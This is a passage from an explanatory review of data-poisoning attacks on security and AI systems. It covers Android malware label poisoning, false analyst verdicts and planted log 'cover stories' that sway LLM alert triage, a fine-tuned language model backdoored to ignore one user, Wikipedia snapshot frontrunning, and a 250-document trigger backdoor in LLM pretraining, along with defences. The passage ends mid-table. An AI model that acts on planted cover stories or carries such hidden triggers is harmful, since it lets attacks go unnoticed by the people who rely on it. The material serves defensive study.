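According to the paper's abstract, as little as 1% poisoned data can cause denial of service, but these results are milder. At 1% poisoning, or 328 apps, no detector lost more than about two percentage points at the looser FPR setting. At the stricter setting of 0.1%, only the neural network lost more than four, and its results already varied widely between training runs. The stricter setting also allows only about four false alarms among the roughly 4,150 benign test apps, so a few unusual apps can move the threshold a long way.

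At 10% poisoning, the damage was serious for the linear model and the neural network. When set to catch 95% of malware, the linear model wrongly flagged 6.0% of benign apps, up from 1.7%. But reaching 10% took 3,287 falsely labelled apps, about a fifth of the benign apps in the training data. An attacker cannot choose which files a developer downloads from VirusTotal, so poisoning a tenth of a randomly sampled dataset would require uploads on a similar scale.

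### Five copies of one app

An attacker who wants to harm one particular app needs far fewer files. Lan and colleagues used TikTok as their target. They created variants that each differed from it in one feature, labelled them all as malware, and checked whether the trained detector would flag the original. On real apps, the attacker could create these differences by adding function calls that never run.

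The next table shows the attack success rate in percent. Five variants make up 0.015% of the training data.

| Detector | 1% FPR: 5 variants | 0.1% FPR: 5 variants | 10 variants | 50 variants | 100 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear model | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 100 | 0 | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Drebin, neural network | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
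| MalScan, random forest | 100 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At a 1% false positive rate, five variants made four of the five detectors flag TikTok every time. The detectors' performance on malware hardly changed at that setting, so ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the attack.

At 0.1%, the linear model never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 variants. A linear model can't easily single out one combination of features. Pushing TikTok's score very high would require raising the weights of features that many other harmless apps share, and the threshold would then rise too. Decision trees can separate a small group of similar apps from everything else, which probably explains why they needed so few variants. However, with that strict threshold, the linear model caught only 57% of malware even on clean data.

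These results come from one target app, and the researchers made the variants by editing feature values, without building real apps. For MaMaDroid, they raised one probability by 0.1. In a real app, the probabilities of all the calls that can follow a given call must add up to 1, so raising one lowers others. The attacker must also get the variants into the dataset. If a developer samples 5% of the available apps, the attacker would need to upload about 100 variants to get an average of five included.

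Lan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a false alarm to damage a developer's reputation, or that a government could use one to suppress an app in the name of national security.

### The Deep k-NN filter

Lan and colleagues tested a filter called Deep k-NN, which removes a training example if most of the k examples closest to it have a different label. Flood and colleagues compared labels between neighbours in a similar way for the intrusion datasets.

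Copies of one app defeat this check because they are compared mostly with each other. Two Drebin variants of TikTok differ in only two features, while an unrelated app may differ in dozens. Among 100 variants, the 11 nearest neighbours of any one are therefore likely to be other variants. These are all labelled "malicious", so the labels agree and the filter keeps them.

With only five variants, each would have at most four others among the 11 nearest neighbours that a filter with k = 11 checks. If the other seven were benign, they would outvote the variants seven to four. The researchers tested the filter only against 100 variants, so it might stop the smallest version of the attack, though the attacker could respond by uploading a few more.

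The table shows the results, in percent, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The last three columns show how much malware each detector caught without poisoned data.

| Detector | Attack success: no filter | k = 3 | k = 11 | Malware caught, clean data: no filter | k = 3 | k = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 57.0 | 62.9 | 60.8 |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 80 | 30 | 0 | 88.2 | 85.3 | 72.6 |
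| Drebin, neural network | 30 | 60 | 80 | 51.9 | 58.8 | 57.0 |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100 | 70 | 0 | 58.9 | 35.3 | 12.1 |
| MalScan, random forest | 100 | 0 | 0 | 66.8 | 18.5 | 14.3 |

With the filter, attack success against MalScan fell to zero, but the detector then caught only 18.5% of malware, down from 66.8%. A detector that flags so little is also less likely to flag TikTok, so the zero is weak evidence that the filter found the poison. The filter gave its best result with the boosted trees, where k = 3 cut attack success from 80% to 30% and the detector lost about three points on clean data.

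At a 1% FPR, the filter did almost nothing to stop the attack, which still succeeded at least 90% of the time against every detector. Success against the neural network rose from 70% to 100%. The filter also reduced clean performance. With k = 11, the share of malware caught fell from 85.4% to 70.1% for MaMaDroid and from 88.6% to 78.6% for MalScan.

The losses probably occur because some real malware resembles harmless apps. Its neighbours are mostly benign, so the filter discards it as mislabelled, and the detector loses its most useful training examples.

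The filter also had mixed results against the general attack, in which the wrong labels belong to unrelated apps. With 10% of the data poisoned, a 0.1% false positive rate and k = 11, it raised the share of malware the neural network caught by about 20 percentage points but lowered the boosted trees' share by about 20 points.

### Allow-lists

Android developers sign their apps with a private key, and rebuilding an app without that key invalidates the signature. Lan and colleagues suggest that antivirus companies could use the original signatures to keep allow-lists of legitimate apps. If the real TikTok is on the list, it will be treated as legitimate even when a poisoned detector labels it malware.

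This protects the listed app but leaves the poison in the training data. A developer could use the same signatures to remove the poison by excluding any app that closely resembles a listed one but has a different signature. That would catch the TikTok variants, but not spoofed versions of an app that nobody has listed, or one that the attacker wrote.

No list of known clean software can be complete. AV-Comparatives notes that vendors' lists differ, and that a vendor may flag a program because it is too new to be listed yet. These lists therefore protect small developers with new apps the least.

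### Inspecting the ignored folder

Lan and colleagues also recommend adding resource files to the features that detectors use. If the training table recorded the malicious file, the model could associate the label with that file instead of with TikTok's permissions and function calls. The model would then be less likely to flag the genuine TikTok, which does not contain the file.

However, checking one more folder isn't enough. In a case study, the researchers put a malicious web-page file in a different folder of a productivity app, and 22 of 62 engines flagged it. A developer could instead scan each part of an app separately to find which part caused the detections. If the only cause is a tiny file that the app never opens, the label should not apply to the app's code. Simply ignoring such files would be risky, because real malware can hide its harmful code among an app's resources and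 load it later.

Running the app would provide a second check that does not depend on recognised fragments. Kaspersky Lab made a similar point about its 2010 experiment, criticising vendors who block files because other vendors do, without examining how the files behave. Running every app in a large dataset would take a lot of computing time, but a developer could run only groups of nearly identical apps with conflicting labels. Lan and colleagues propose looking for such groups as future work.

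### Waiting before labelling

New malware often has few detections at first, so a developer can wait a few weeks and rescan it before assigning a label. In *MalFusion*, Sri Shaila G and Michalis Faloutsos altered the text strings inside malware for small devices such as routers and measured how the verdicts changed over time. The average number of engines that flagged one set of programs fell from about 25 to between two and three. Using the paper's threshold of eight engines, a developer who labelled the files at that point would have recorded them all as benign. Within two weeks, roughly 20 engines flagged the same files.

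Waiting therefore corrects the labels of malware that first appears benign, but the experiment also showed a way to get a harmless program labeled as malware. Once the engines had begun to detect the altered strings, G and Faloutsos put those strings into a harmless program, and engines flagged it too. The program was a sorting routine of only 41 lines, so the added text probably made up much of the file. A full-sized app with the same strings might be less likely to be flagged.

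Lan and colleagues did not test delayed labelling against AndroVenom, but delay would probably do little to stop the attack. The added file is already well known, so engines flag the app on the first day and vendors have no reason to change the verdict later. Lan and colleagues note that 13 detections fall within the range that Zhu and colleagues found stable over time. If vendors copy each other, the count may even rise, as it did for the German magazine's clean file. Microsoft corrected its printer mistake within hours because customers complained, but nobody is likely to complain about a false label on an altered app that exists only to be scanned.

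## Alert labels set by analysts, users and AI triage

Antivirus engines can classify a file, but they cannot determine whether an accounts office should be running a new script at 02:14. The label for that kind of alert comes from whoever closes it, which may be an analyst, an employee who presses a "report" button, or an AI system. An attacker who can influence those verdicts can poison the labels without modifying the training table directly.

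### From closed alert to training label

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system that learns directly from analysts' verdicts. A language model reads each new alert and either dismisses it or escalates it to an analyst. The model follows a "skill", a text document of a few thousand words that explains how the company judges that type of alert. Training rewrites the document without changing the model's weights.

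REFINE starts with 100 past alerts of one type, each with the verdict an analyst gave it during daily work. A language model uses them all to write a first version of the skill. REFINE then tries the skill on five alerts at a time, compares the results with the analysts' verdicts, and has a language model revise the text. At the end, it keeps the most accurate version that escalates every alert the analysts escalated. If no version does, all alerts go to humans.

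Chen and colleagues tested this on four types of alert from a large company's SOC. On later alerts, the finished skills still escalated every threat in three of the types and 81% of threats in the fourth.

The safety rule depends entirely on the analysts' verdicts, though. A "threat" here means an alert that an analyst escalated, so a real attack that an analyst dismissed counts as harmless. A skill is then scored as more accurate if it also dismisses the attack than if it escalates it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the labels reflect one company's practice, and they assume that nobody manipulates the alerts or the labels.

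An attacker might not need many false verdicts. Only eight of the 100 training alerts about programs that access stored Windows credentials were threats. If somebody had changed two of those verdicts to "dismiss", the rule would have protected only the other six, and REFINE would have favoured versions that dismissed the two. According to the instructions for revising the skill, similar alerts with different verdicts often differ in some other way, and the language model should look for the explanation. This could make the problem worse, because the model might invent a reason for a false verdict and write it into the skill. These are inferences, since Chen and colleagues did not test poisoned verdicts. Because the skill is a text document rather than a set of weights, an operator can read it and may notice a strange exception.

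Microsoft has trained a more conventional model on verdicts from many customers. Freitas and Gharib (2024) explain in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* that the system retrains every week on incidents (groups of related alerts) and the verdicts of customers' analysts. If an incident has conflicting verdicts, the system uses the majority verdict and treats a tie as a real attack. It keeps at most 1,000 incidents that share both a verdict and a combination of detection rules. Freitas and Gharib added this cap to save memory, but it would also limit an attacker who floods the data with copies.

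Before release, Microsoft checks that the new model's quality is within a few percentage points of the previous one's. This check would catch a badly damaged model, but it would probably miss one that had learned to ignore a single attack technique, because the change in overall quality would be small and the test incidents carry the same kind of verdicts as the training incidents.

### Who can change a verdict

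In the simplest case, a malicious insider working as an analyst closes a real attack as a false alarm. The false verdict will look like an ordinary mistake, since honest experts make plenty of them. For *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that investigate incidents, one security engineer labelled each case and another reviewed it. They disagreed on about 8% of cases.

An outsider who steals an analyst's account has the same power. In some products, the account can also influence how AI judges later alerts. Analysts can correct Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent in plain language. For email alerts, they can save a correction as a "lesson", which the agent then uses as evidence on similar alerts, so one false lesson could affect many verdicts.

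Flooding requires no account. An attacker triggers hundreds of harmless alerts that resemble the planned attack, and analysts correctly close them as harmless. This is clean-label poisoning, and it can mislead the analysts as well as the model. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) cites earlier work in which large organisations faced up to 232 incidents a day and never resolved 51% of them. An analyst who has closed 200 near-identical alerts that week is unlikely to examine the next one closely.

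A flood of incidents can also do damage before anyone reaches a verdict on them. Freitas and colleagues' system ranks incidents in the queues of Microsoft's customers. It gives more weight to features that were rare in the past 30 days, such as an unusual attack technique, much as the log detector NLLog does with rare words. If an attacker causes thousands of incidents with one of these features, the feature loses weight, and a real attack that has it may rank lower. Freitas and colleagues name this risk, monitor for sudden shifts in how common features are, and can return to an earlier model.

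Attackers can try to sway an AI triage system through log text they control, such as the path of their own program or the justification for a request. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this in a simulated company. Plain commands to classify the alert as benign hardly ever worked, but plausible cover stories did better. An automated attacker wrote a story, saw the verdict and tried again, targeting only attacks that the triage model had not dismissed on its own. Google's small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite model dismissed 22% of these on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. The larger Gemini 4 dismissed 17% on the first attempt and still 17% within four.

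The first-attempt figures are probably the better guide, because a real attacker rarely sees the verdict. An attacker might also get a false "benign" verdict without a cover story, by suppressing log entries. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that AI triage systems dismiss attack alerts more often when their searches return no records.

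Verdicts can also go wrong in the other direction. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on a defence that writes new rules for itself after detecting something harmful. The attacker carries out a real attack, without tampering with the stored rules, and the defence adds a rule that stops it but also causes a lasting loss of service.

### The "Alice" experiment

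*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) tests the effect of false verdicts that all concern one person. In the scenario, a security team at a critical infrastructure operator downloads a language model that someone has fine-tuned, or trained further, to sort alerts. The poisoned training table would look the same if someone inside the company had falsely closed the alerts.

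The ordinary data consisted of 1,000 invented alerts about suspicious programs, 850 benign and 150 malicious. Each had a user's name, a line of text and a label. Karlsen and Eilertsen then wrote 200 malicious alerts from a user called Alice and labelled them all benign. They added 100 of these to the ordinary alerts and kept the other 100 for testing. They fine-tuned two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, and limited each to answering "benign" or "malicious".

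| Model | Training | Overall accuracy | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean alerts | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Poisoned alerts | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Clean alerts | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B | Poisoned alerts | 82.7% | 100% |

After poisoning, Llama dismissed all of Alice's malicious alerts, up from 20% with clean training. Its overall accuracy was 13 points lower than with clean training, but a team that could compare it only with the original model would have seen accuracy rise from 18% to 82.7%. Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that a model can appear clearly improved despite having a complete blind spot.

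The effect on Qwen is harder to interpret because the version trained without false labels already dismissed 71% of Alice's alerts.

The accuracy figures are also a problem. About 85% of the ordinary alerts are benign, so a program that labeled every alert benign would score about 85%, more than either poisoned model. Both poisoned models scored exactly 82.7%, and the untrained Qwen scored 17.3%. These two scores add up to 100%, as one would expect if, on the same test set, the untrained model labeled every alert malicious and the poisoned models labeled every alert benign. The poison would then have broken the detectors for every user, not just Alice.

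This is only a guess from the published figures, because the paper does not report how often the poisoned models dismissed other users' malicious alerts. But it is plausible. The 100 false labels made up 9% of the combined data and 40% of its malicious alerts, so a model could easily have learned to rarely label an alert malicious. Karlsen and Eilertsen did not test smaller amounts of poison.

They acknowledge that the data was artificial. Every alert had the same simple structure, which made the name unusually easy for the model to pick up. Real alerts have dozens of fields, and a real user like Alice would also appear in thousands of correctly labelled benign alerts. The experiment shows that false verdicts about one user can teach a language model to dismiss that user's attacks, but it is weak evidence that the damage stays limited to that user or would go unnoticed.

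### AI verdicts reused as labels

Poor AI triage can fill a training table with false labels even if nobody is attacking it. Canale measured how often two models wrongly closed alerts over two simulated days at a company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. Other software had already filtered about 420,000 events a day down to 114 scored alerts in total, of which 49 were false alarms. Another 59 showed the model at least one event from a real attack. (The other six belonged to attacks but did not show the model any such event, and the figures below leave them out.)

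The models closed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also closed between a third and a half of the attack alerts. Some attacks had set off several alerts, so an analyst might still have seen one that stayed open, but the models closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks.

Canale did not retrain any model on these verdicts. But suppose an engineer exported the closed alerts and labelled them all "benign". The rest of this example is an inference from Canale's counts.

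| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms closed (correct labels) | 45 of 49 | 44 of 49 |
| Attack alerts closed (wrong labels) | 31 of 59 | 21 of 59 |
| Share of "benign" labels that are wrong | 41% | 32% |

The last row exaggerates the problem, because the simulation contains far more attacks than a real company would see. If 100 of 10,000 alerts were attacks, Gemini 4's rates would add about 8,900 correct "benign" labels and 36 wrong ones to the table, an error rate of 0.4%. An engineer who spot-checked 100 of those labels would probably find no errors. But 36 of the 100 attacks would still be mislabeled, regardless of the number of false alarms. A detector learns what attacks look like from those 100 examples, so the lower error rate does little to reduce the harm.

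The wrong labels would probably also be concentrated among unfamiliar types of attack. Canale trained a small language model on correctly labelled alerts, then tested it on attack types that were in its training data and types that were not. The model wrongly closed 11% of alerts from familiar types and 36% from unfamiliar ones. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts, raised the figure for unfamiliar types to between 43% and 86%. If verdicts like these became labels, a detector trained on them would learn the least about new attacks.

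In Canale's recommended design, fixed rules send high-risk alerts straight to analysts, and the model can close the rest only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9. With this design, the model's verdicts caused no missed attacks in the first three simulated worlds, but the design missed four of 128 attacks in three new ones.

Even so, the model closed 109 alerts that showed attack events in those first three worlds. Each attack still had another alert that stayed open. This is a good result for an analyst, who needs only one open alert to start an investigation, but it would put 109 wrong labels in a training table. Once an analyst has confirmed an attack, a company that wants to reuse such verdicts should at least relabel every closed alert that belongs to it.

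Training data should also keep AI verdicts separate from human ones. Microsoft's agent closes false alarms on its own and records its verdicts in the same classification field that analysts use. It assigns each alert to its own account, so engineers can filter out its verdicts, but they have to remember to do so.

### "Not spam" reports at Gmail

Attackers have tried to poison labels on a large scale in email, where anyone with an account can label messages. Gmail uses people's reports of what is and isn't spam to build its classifiers, according to *In depth analysis of the lessons we learned while protecting Gmail users*.

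*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups report huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", hoping that Google's filter will learn to let similar messages through. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not state how many reports the spammers sent or whether the filter got worse, so the account is good evidence that attackers try this but does not show how well it works.

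User reports can come from stolen accounts. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages. This let the spammers keep sending from the same addresses for longer. The researchers looked for groups of accounts that voted alike and identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

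Spammers can poison a spam filter without falsifying any reports. In a 2008 attack, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues filled spam with ordinary words and made the SpamBayes filter useless with access to 1% of its training messages. Those messages really were spam, so people who reported them as spam were right.

A SOC has a few dozen labellers at most, and an attacker cannot simply sign up as one. That makes mass voting impractical, but it also means each stolen account supplies a much larger share of the labels.

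### Checking verdicts before training on them

Bursztein recommends preventing any small group of users from supplying a large share of the training data, for example by limiting how many reports each user can contribute. This works well against a few busy accounts, but a limit of ten reports per account would still let through 11 million reports from 1.1 million hijacked accounts. The limit is also a problem in a SOC, where one analyst may handle most of the alerts of a certain type, so capping that analyst's verdicts could discard most of the data on those alerts.

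If a second analyst has to confirm every "benign" verdict, one insider or stolen account can't get a false one accepted alone. Few SOCs have the staff to do this for every alert, so they would have to check a sample. If a second analyst reviews a random 5% of these verdicts, an attacker who needs 100 false closures, as in the "Alice" experiment, has less than a 1% chance of avoiding review entirely. The chance rises to 90% for an attacker who needs only two, as in the REFINE example. It therefore makes sense to review a larger share of the rare alert types, and every verdict in a set as small as REFINE's.

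The reviewer also has to look at the evidence afresh. Tsegai and colleagues found that when an AI system reviewed its own decisions in the same conversation, it introduced more errors than it corrected. In their alternative, the system proposes a verdict, which is then challenged independently, and dismissing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. Independent review doesn't help if the evidence is false, because the same false evidence can mislead two honest reviewers.

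A company can give more weight to alert labels from people whose past verdicts proved correct. This reduces the effect of careless analysts and newly created accounts. It does little against an attacker who steals an account with a good record, or who behaves well for months to earn trust.

A fixed limit on influence is safer, since it holds however trusted the account is. Freitas and colleagues built one for their ranking system, though Microsoft has not switched it on. Each time an analyst marks a feature as unimportant, the feature's weight for that customer falls by about 11%. Six such votes in a row halve the weight, and further votes have no effect. But an attacker would need only six false votes to reach that limit, and halving a weight may be enough to push an incident off the first page of the queue.

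**Planted test alerts.** Bursztein also recommends a "golden" dataset of known attacks and normal content that every new classifier must judge correctly before release. Its labels don't depend on anyone's recent verdicts, unlike those in rows held back from a poisoned table. Canale's simulation supports a nightly version of this test, with newly generated attacks whose correct labels the tester knows. The main results for a new simulated world stayed within three standard deviations of their reference values, so a larger change would be a reason to investigate. Canale did not use the tests to look for a poisoned model.

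A SOC could also plant such alerts in its analysts' queue and measure how often each analyst gets them wrong, though dishonest analysts may recognise the tests and answer them correctly. A SOC can only use a test set to find the blind spots that the test's author thought of. If the set has no alerts from Alice, the SOC won't learn from it that the model ignores her.

Microsoft's triage agent records every correction, including the user, the date, the old and new verdicts, and the resulting lesson. A correction affects later verdicts only if the analyst explicitly chooses to teach the agent. However, the analyst who wrote the lesson can also save it, and an administrator can veto it only afterwards.

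The agent also checks whether new feedback conflicts with earlier feedback. If an attacker has already planted a false lesson, an honest analyst who tries to correct it will get a conflict message, and someone must reject the old lesson first. This is inconvenient, but it may alert the company to the false lesson. Once an administrator rejects the lesson, the agent stops using it. A model trained on false labels is harder to repair, because the company has to remove the labels and retrain it. The log makes this possible by listing everything a compromised account changed, but it doesn't reveal that the account was compromised, because the entries are under the real analyst's name.

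Companies often discover intrusions weeks after the first alerts, so waiting before training on new verdicts would give them time to find and correct some of the false ones. None of these studies measured how many. REFINE's results suggest that waiting could also make triage less accurate. For alerts about stored credentials, its accuracy fell from 91% on the training alerts to 54% on later ones. The skill still caught every threat, but it escalated many harmless programs. About 88% of the later benign alerts came from programs that had not appeared in training, such as newly installed security tools. Chen and colleagues therefore retrain on the most recent verdicts, which nobody has had time to correct. A compromise would be to accept new "malicious" verdicts at once and hold back new "benign" ones, though this would cause more false alarms in the meantime.

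**Per-user error checks.** A detector can miss every attack involving one employee with little effect on its overall accuracy. If 1% of a company's attacks involve Alice's account, missing all of them lowers recall by only one percentage point. Breaking the results down by user would expose the problem, but only for users with enough confirmed attacks, and most employees will have none.

A company can get around this by making its own test alerts. It takes alerts from confirmed attacks, replaces the user's name with each employee's, and checks whether the verdict changes. With a thousand employees and 50 attacks, that is 50,000 short queries. The test would also have shown whether Karlsen and Eilertsen's models ignored only Alice or everyone. It works only if the blind spot is tied to a name. An attacker could have tied it to a computer, a program or a time of day instead, so the company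 would also have to vary each of those and their combinations.

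## Web-scraped datasets: expired domains, Wikipedia snapshots and planted pages

Anyone can publish a web page, whereas an outsider has to steal an account to change an analyst's verdict. Large image and language models learn from billions of pages on the open web, and the hard part for an attacker is getting a particular page into a particular dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can do this by buying websites that a dataset already lists or by editing Wikipedia shortly before its regular snapshot.

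### Buying expired domains

Many image datasets are published as lists of web addresses, each with a caption or a person's name, and each developer downloads the images from the original websites. File size and concerns about copyright and privacy discourage publishers from distributing copies. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion images, which amount to several hundred terabytes.

The images can change after the dataset's list of addresses and captions is published. If the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. The next developer to download the dataset gets the new picture with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the developer see different content at the same address. The attacker cannot edit the captions or add addresses to the list.

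In May and August 2022, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked whether a registrar was selling the expired ones. They then calculated how many images $1,000 would buy, starting with the domains that had the most images per dollar. The table shows six of the datasets. The figures in the last two columns are minimums.

| Dataset | Year | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
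|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

Older datasets tend to have a larger share of their pictures on domains that are for sale, because more of their domains have expired. But that share is fewer than 200 pictures in PubFig (0.32%) and about 200,000 in LAION-400M (0.05%). At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 41,000 pictures, for no more than $60 a year.

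Even a new dataset can contain links to expired domains. COYO-700M was released while Carlini and colleagues were writing their paper. Its list of images had taken nearly a year to collect, and some of the earliest domains had expired before the release. On the day it came out, an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of the images for $1,000.

The attack affects only developers who download the images after the purchase. To count them, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests there. By this measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. Most downloaders requested the images in the order of the dataset's list, which is random, so they were almost certainly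 working from the list. The researchers' server answered every request with a "not found" error, so nobody received a poisoned image.

They also looked for signs that anyone had already used the attack. In CC3M, for which they had the original pictures, they found one domain that had changed hands and now returned different images. Its new owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They also checked a few thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious. This is some evidence that nobody had carried out a large attack by 2022, but a sample of that size could easily have missed a small one.

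### From replaced pictures to wrong answers

An attacker who cannot change the captions can replace pictures whose captions already suit the attack. Suppose the attacker wants a model to classify a particular photo of a dog as an apple. They find 1,000 pictures with "apple" in the caption on cheap expired domains and replace them all with the dog photo. The model then trains on 1,000 examples that pair the dog photo with the word "apple". This has the same effect as label flipping, although the attacker changed only the pictures.

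Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M. They trained a CLIP model, which learns to match images with text, and tried to make it misclassify ten images, replacing 1,000 pictures for each. The attack worked on 60% of the target images. In a second test, they substituted harmless images for pictures whose captions the dataset marked as unsafe. The safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which relies on the same kind of model, then flagged 90% of the harmless images as sexual or otherwise unsafe.

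A thousand pictures are only 0.00025% of the dataset. With ten targets per test and a single trained model, the success rates are rough, but they show that controlling the pictures alone can be enough for an attack to succeed. The domains for each test would have cost less than $1,000 in total.

### Why hashes reject honest pictures

The obvious fix is to publish a cryptographic hash of each picture with the dataset, so that download tools can discard any picture that has changed. Carlini and colleagues suggested this to the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six of the datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, now come with SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

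Hashes help only if the developer checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub had included hashes for years, but for each dataset only one of the six most popular download scripts could verify them. The maintainers of LAION-400M made the check optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes.

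Developers have a practical reason to skip the hash check. Websites often compress, crop or resize their pictures, or replace them with sharper copies, so the hashes no longer match. Carlini and colleagues compared CC3M's original pictures from 2018 with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard 62% of the pictures still available, nearly all of which had presumably changed for innocent reasons.

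A check that uses perceptual hashes rejects fewer harmless pictures, because these hashes stay much the same when a picture is resized or compressed. COYO-700M includes them. However, an attacker can design a picture that looks completely different from the original but has the same perceptual hash, so the check doesn't reliably exclude poisoned pictures.

The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it does not reveal a new weakness. Carlini and colleagues replied that the checks were missing from every large dataset of the past decade. Both points seem right. The defence against split-view poisoning is well understood, but developers who use it lose a lot of data.

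### Editing Wikipedia just before the snapshot

An attacker can edit a Wikipedia article for free, but volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia forbids developers from crawling its live site and instead publishes snapshots of every article, made on the 1st and 20th of each month for the English edition. A false sentence that is online when Wikipedia copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the website five minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning, because the attacker edits the article just before it is copied.

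The attacker needs to know when the process will reach the article. Several programs copy the articles in parallel, each working through its own part of a numbered list, and the whole job takes almost a day. Wikipedia publishes the start time, and the pace hardly changes from one snapshot to the next. The predicted time for article i is therefore

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

where t₀ is the start of the new snapshot, t₀,prev the start of the previous one, and tᵢ,prev the time when the previous one reached the article. If the last snapshot began at 02:00 and reached the article at 11:30, and the next begins at 03:00, the attacker should expect it at about 12:30.

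Wikipedia does not publish tᵢ,prev, but anyone can estimate it from the public edit history. If the snapshot contains an edit from 11:20 but lacks one from 11:45, the program must have copied the article between those times. Edits to articles just before and after it in the list narrow the interval further. The resulting predictions were usually within about 30 minutes of the best estimate of the true time, which was uncertain by about another half hour.

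Carlini and colleagues estimated how long a false edit would survive by studying 18 months of edits, without making any themselves. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. An attacker has to edit early enough to get into the snapshot, but late enough that editors are unlikely to revert the change first. The researchers estimate that with the best timing, 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the English snapshot. The true figure could be higher, because they count an edit as too late if there is any chance that the program had already copied the article. It could also be lower, because they ignore the limits and bans that Wikipedia would impose on anyone making thousands of bad edits.

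Smaller Wikipedia editions are often easier to attack because copying them takes less time and the timing is more predictable. Of the 35 other languages analysed, 22 were more vulnerable than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% of edits. Multilingual training datasets also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones.

One possible fix is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep a false edit online for the whole process. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a snapshot takes 24 hours and vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to catch, random ordering would protect about 90% of articles. Another possible fix is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Of the vandalism that editors catch, they revert about half within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would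 cut the vandalism left in the snapshot by a factor of five. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

### 250 documents

Attackers who can plant text also need to know how much of it is needed to poison a model. Earlier experiments on pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, expressed this amount as a percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that it is better expressed as a fixed number of documents. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study with researchers from Oxford and ETH Zurich.

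The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They usually used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, but some runs used half or twice as much. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data. Including repeated runs, they trained 72 models.

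The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. According to Anthropic, each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

Souly and colleagues measured this by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and an increase of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200, while the attack failed with 100. They did not test any number in between.

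The table compares this result with two rules that assume a fixed percentage of poisoned data. The fourth column shows how many poisoned documents each model would need if the smallest model needed 250 and the percentage stayed the same for every model. The last column uses the 0.1% share that an earlier study assumed. All the figures assume 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, the average in the experiment.

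| Model | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents at a constant 0.0035% | Documents at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
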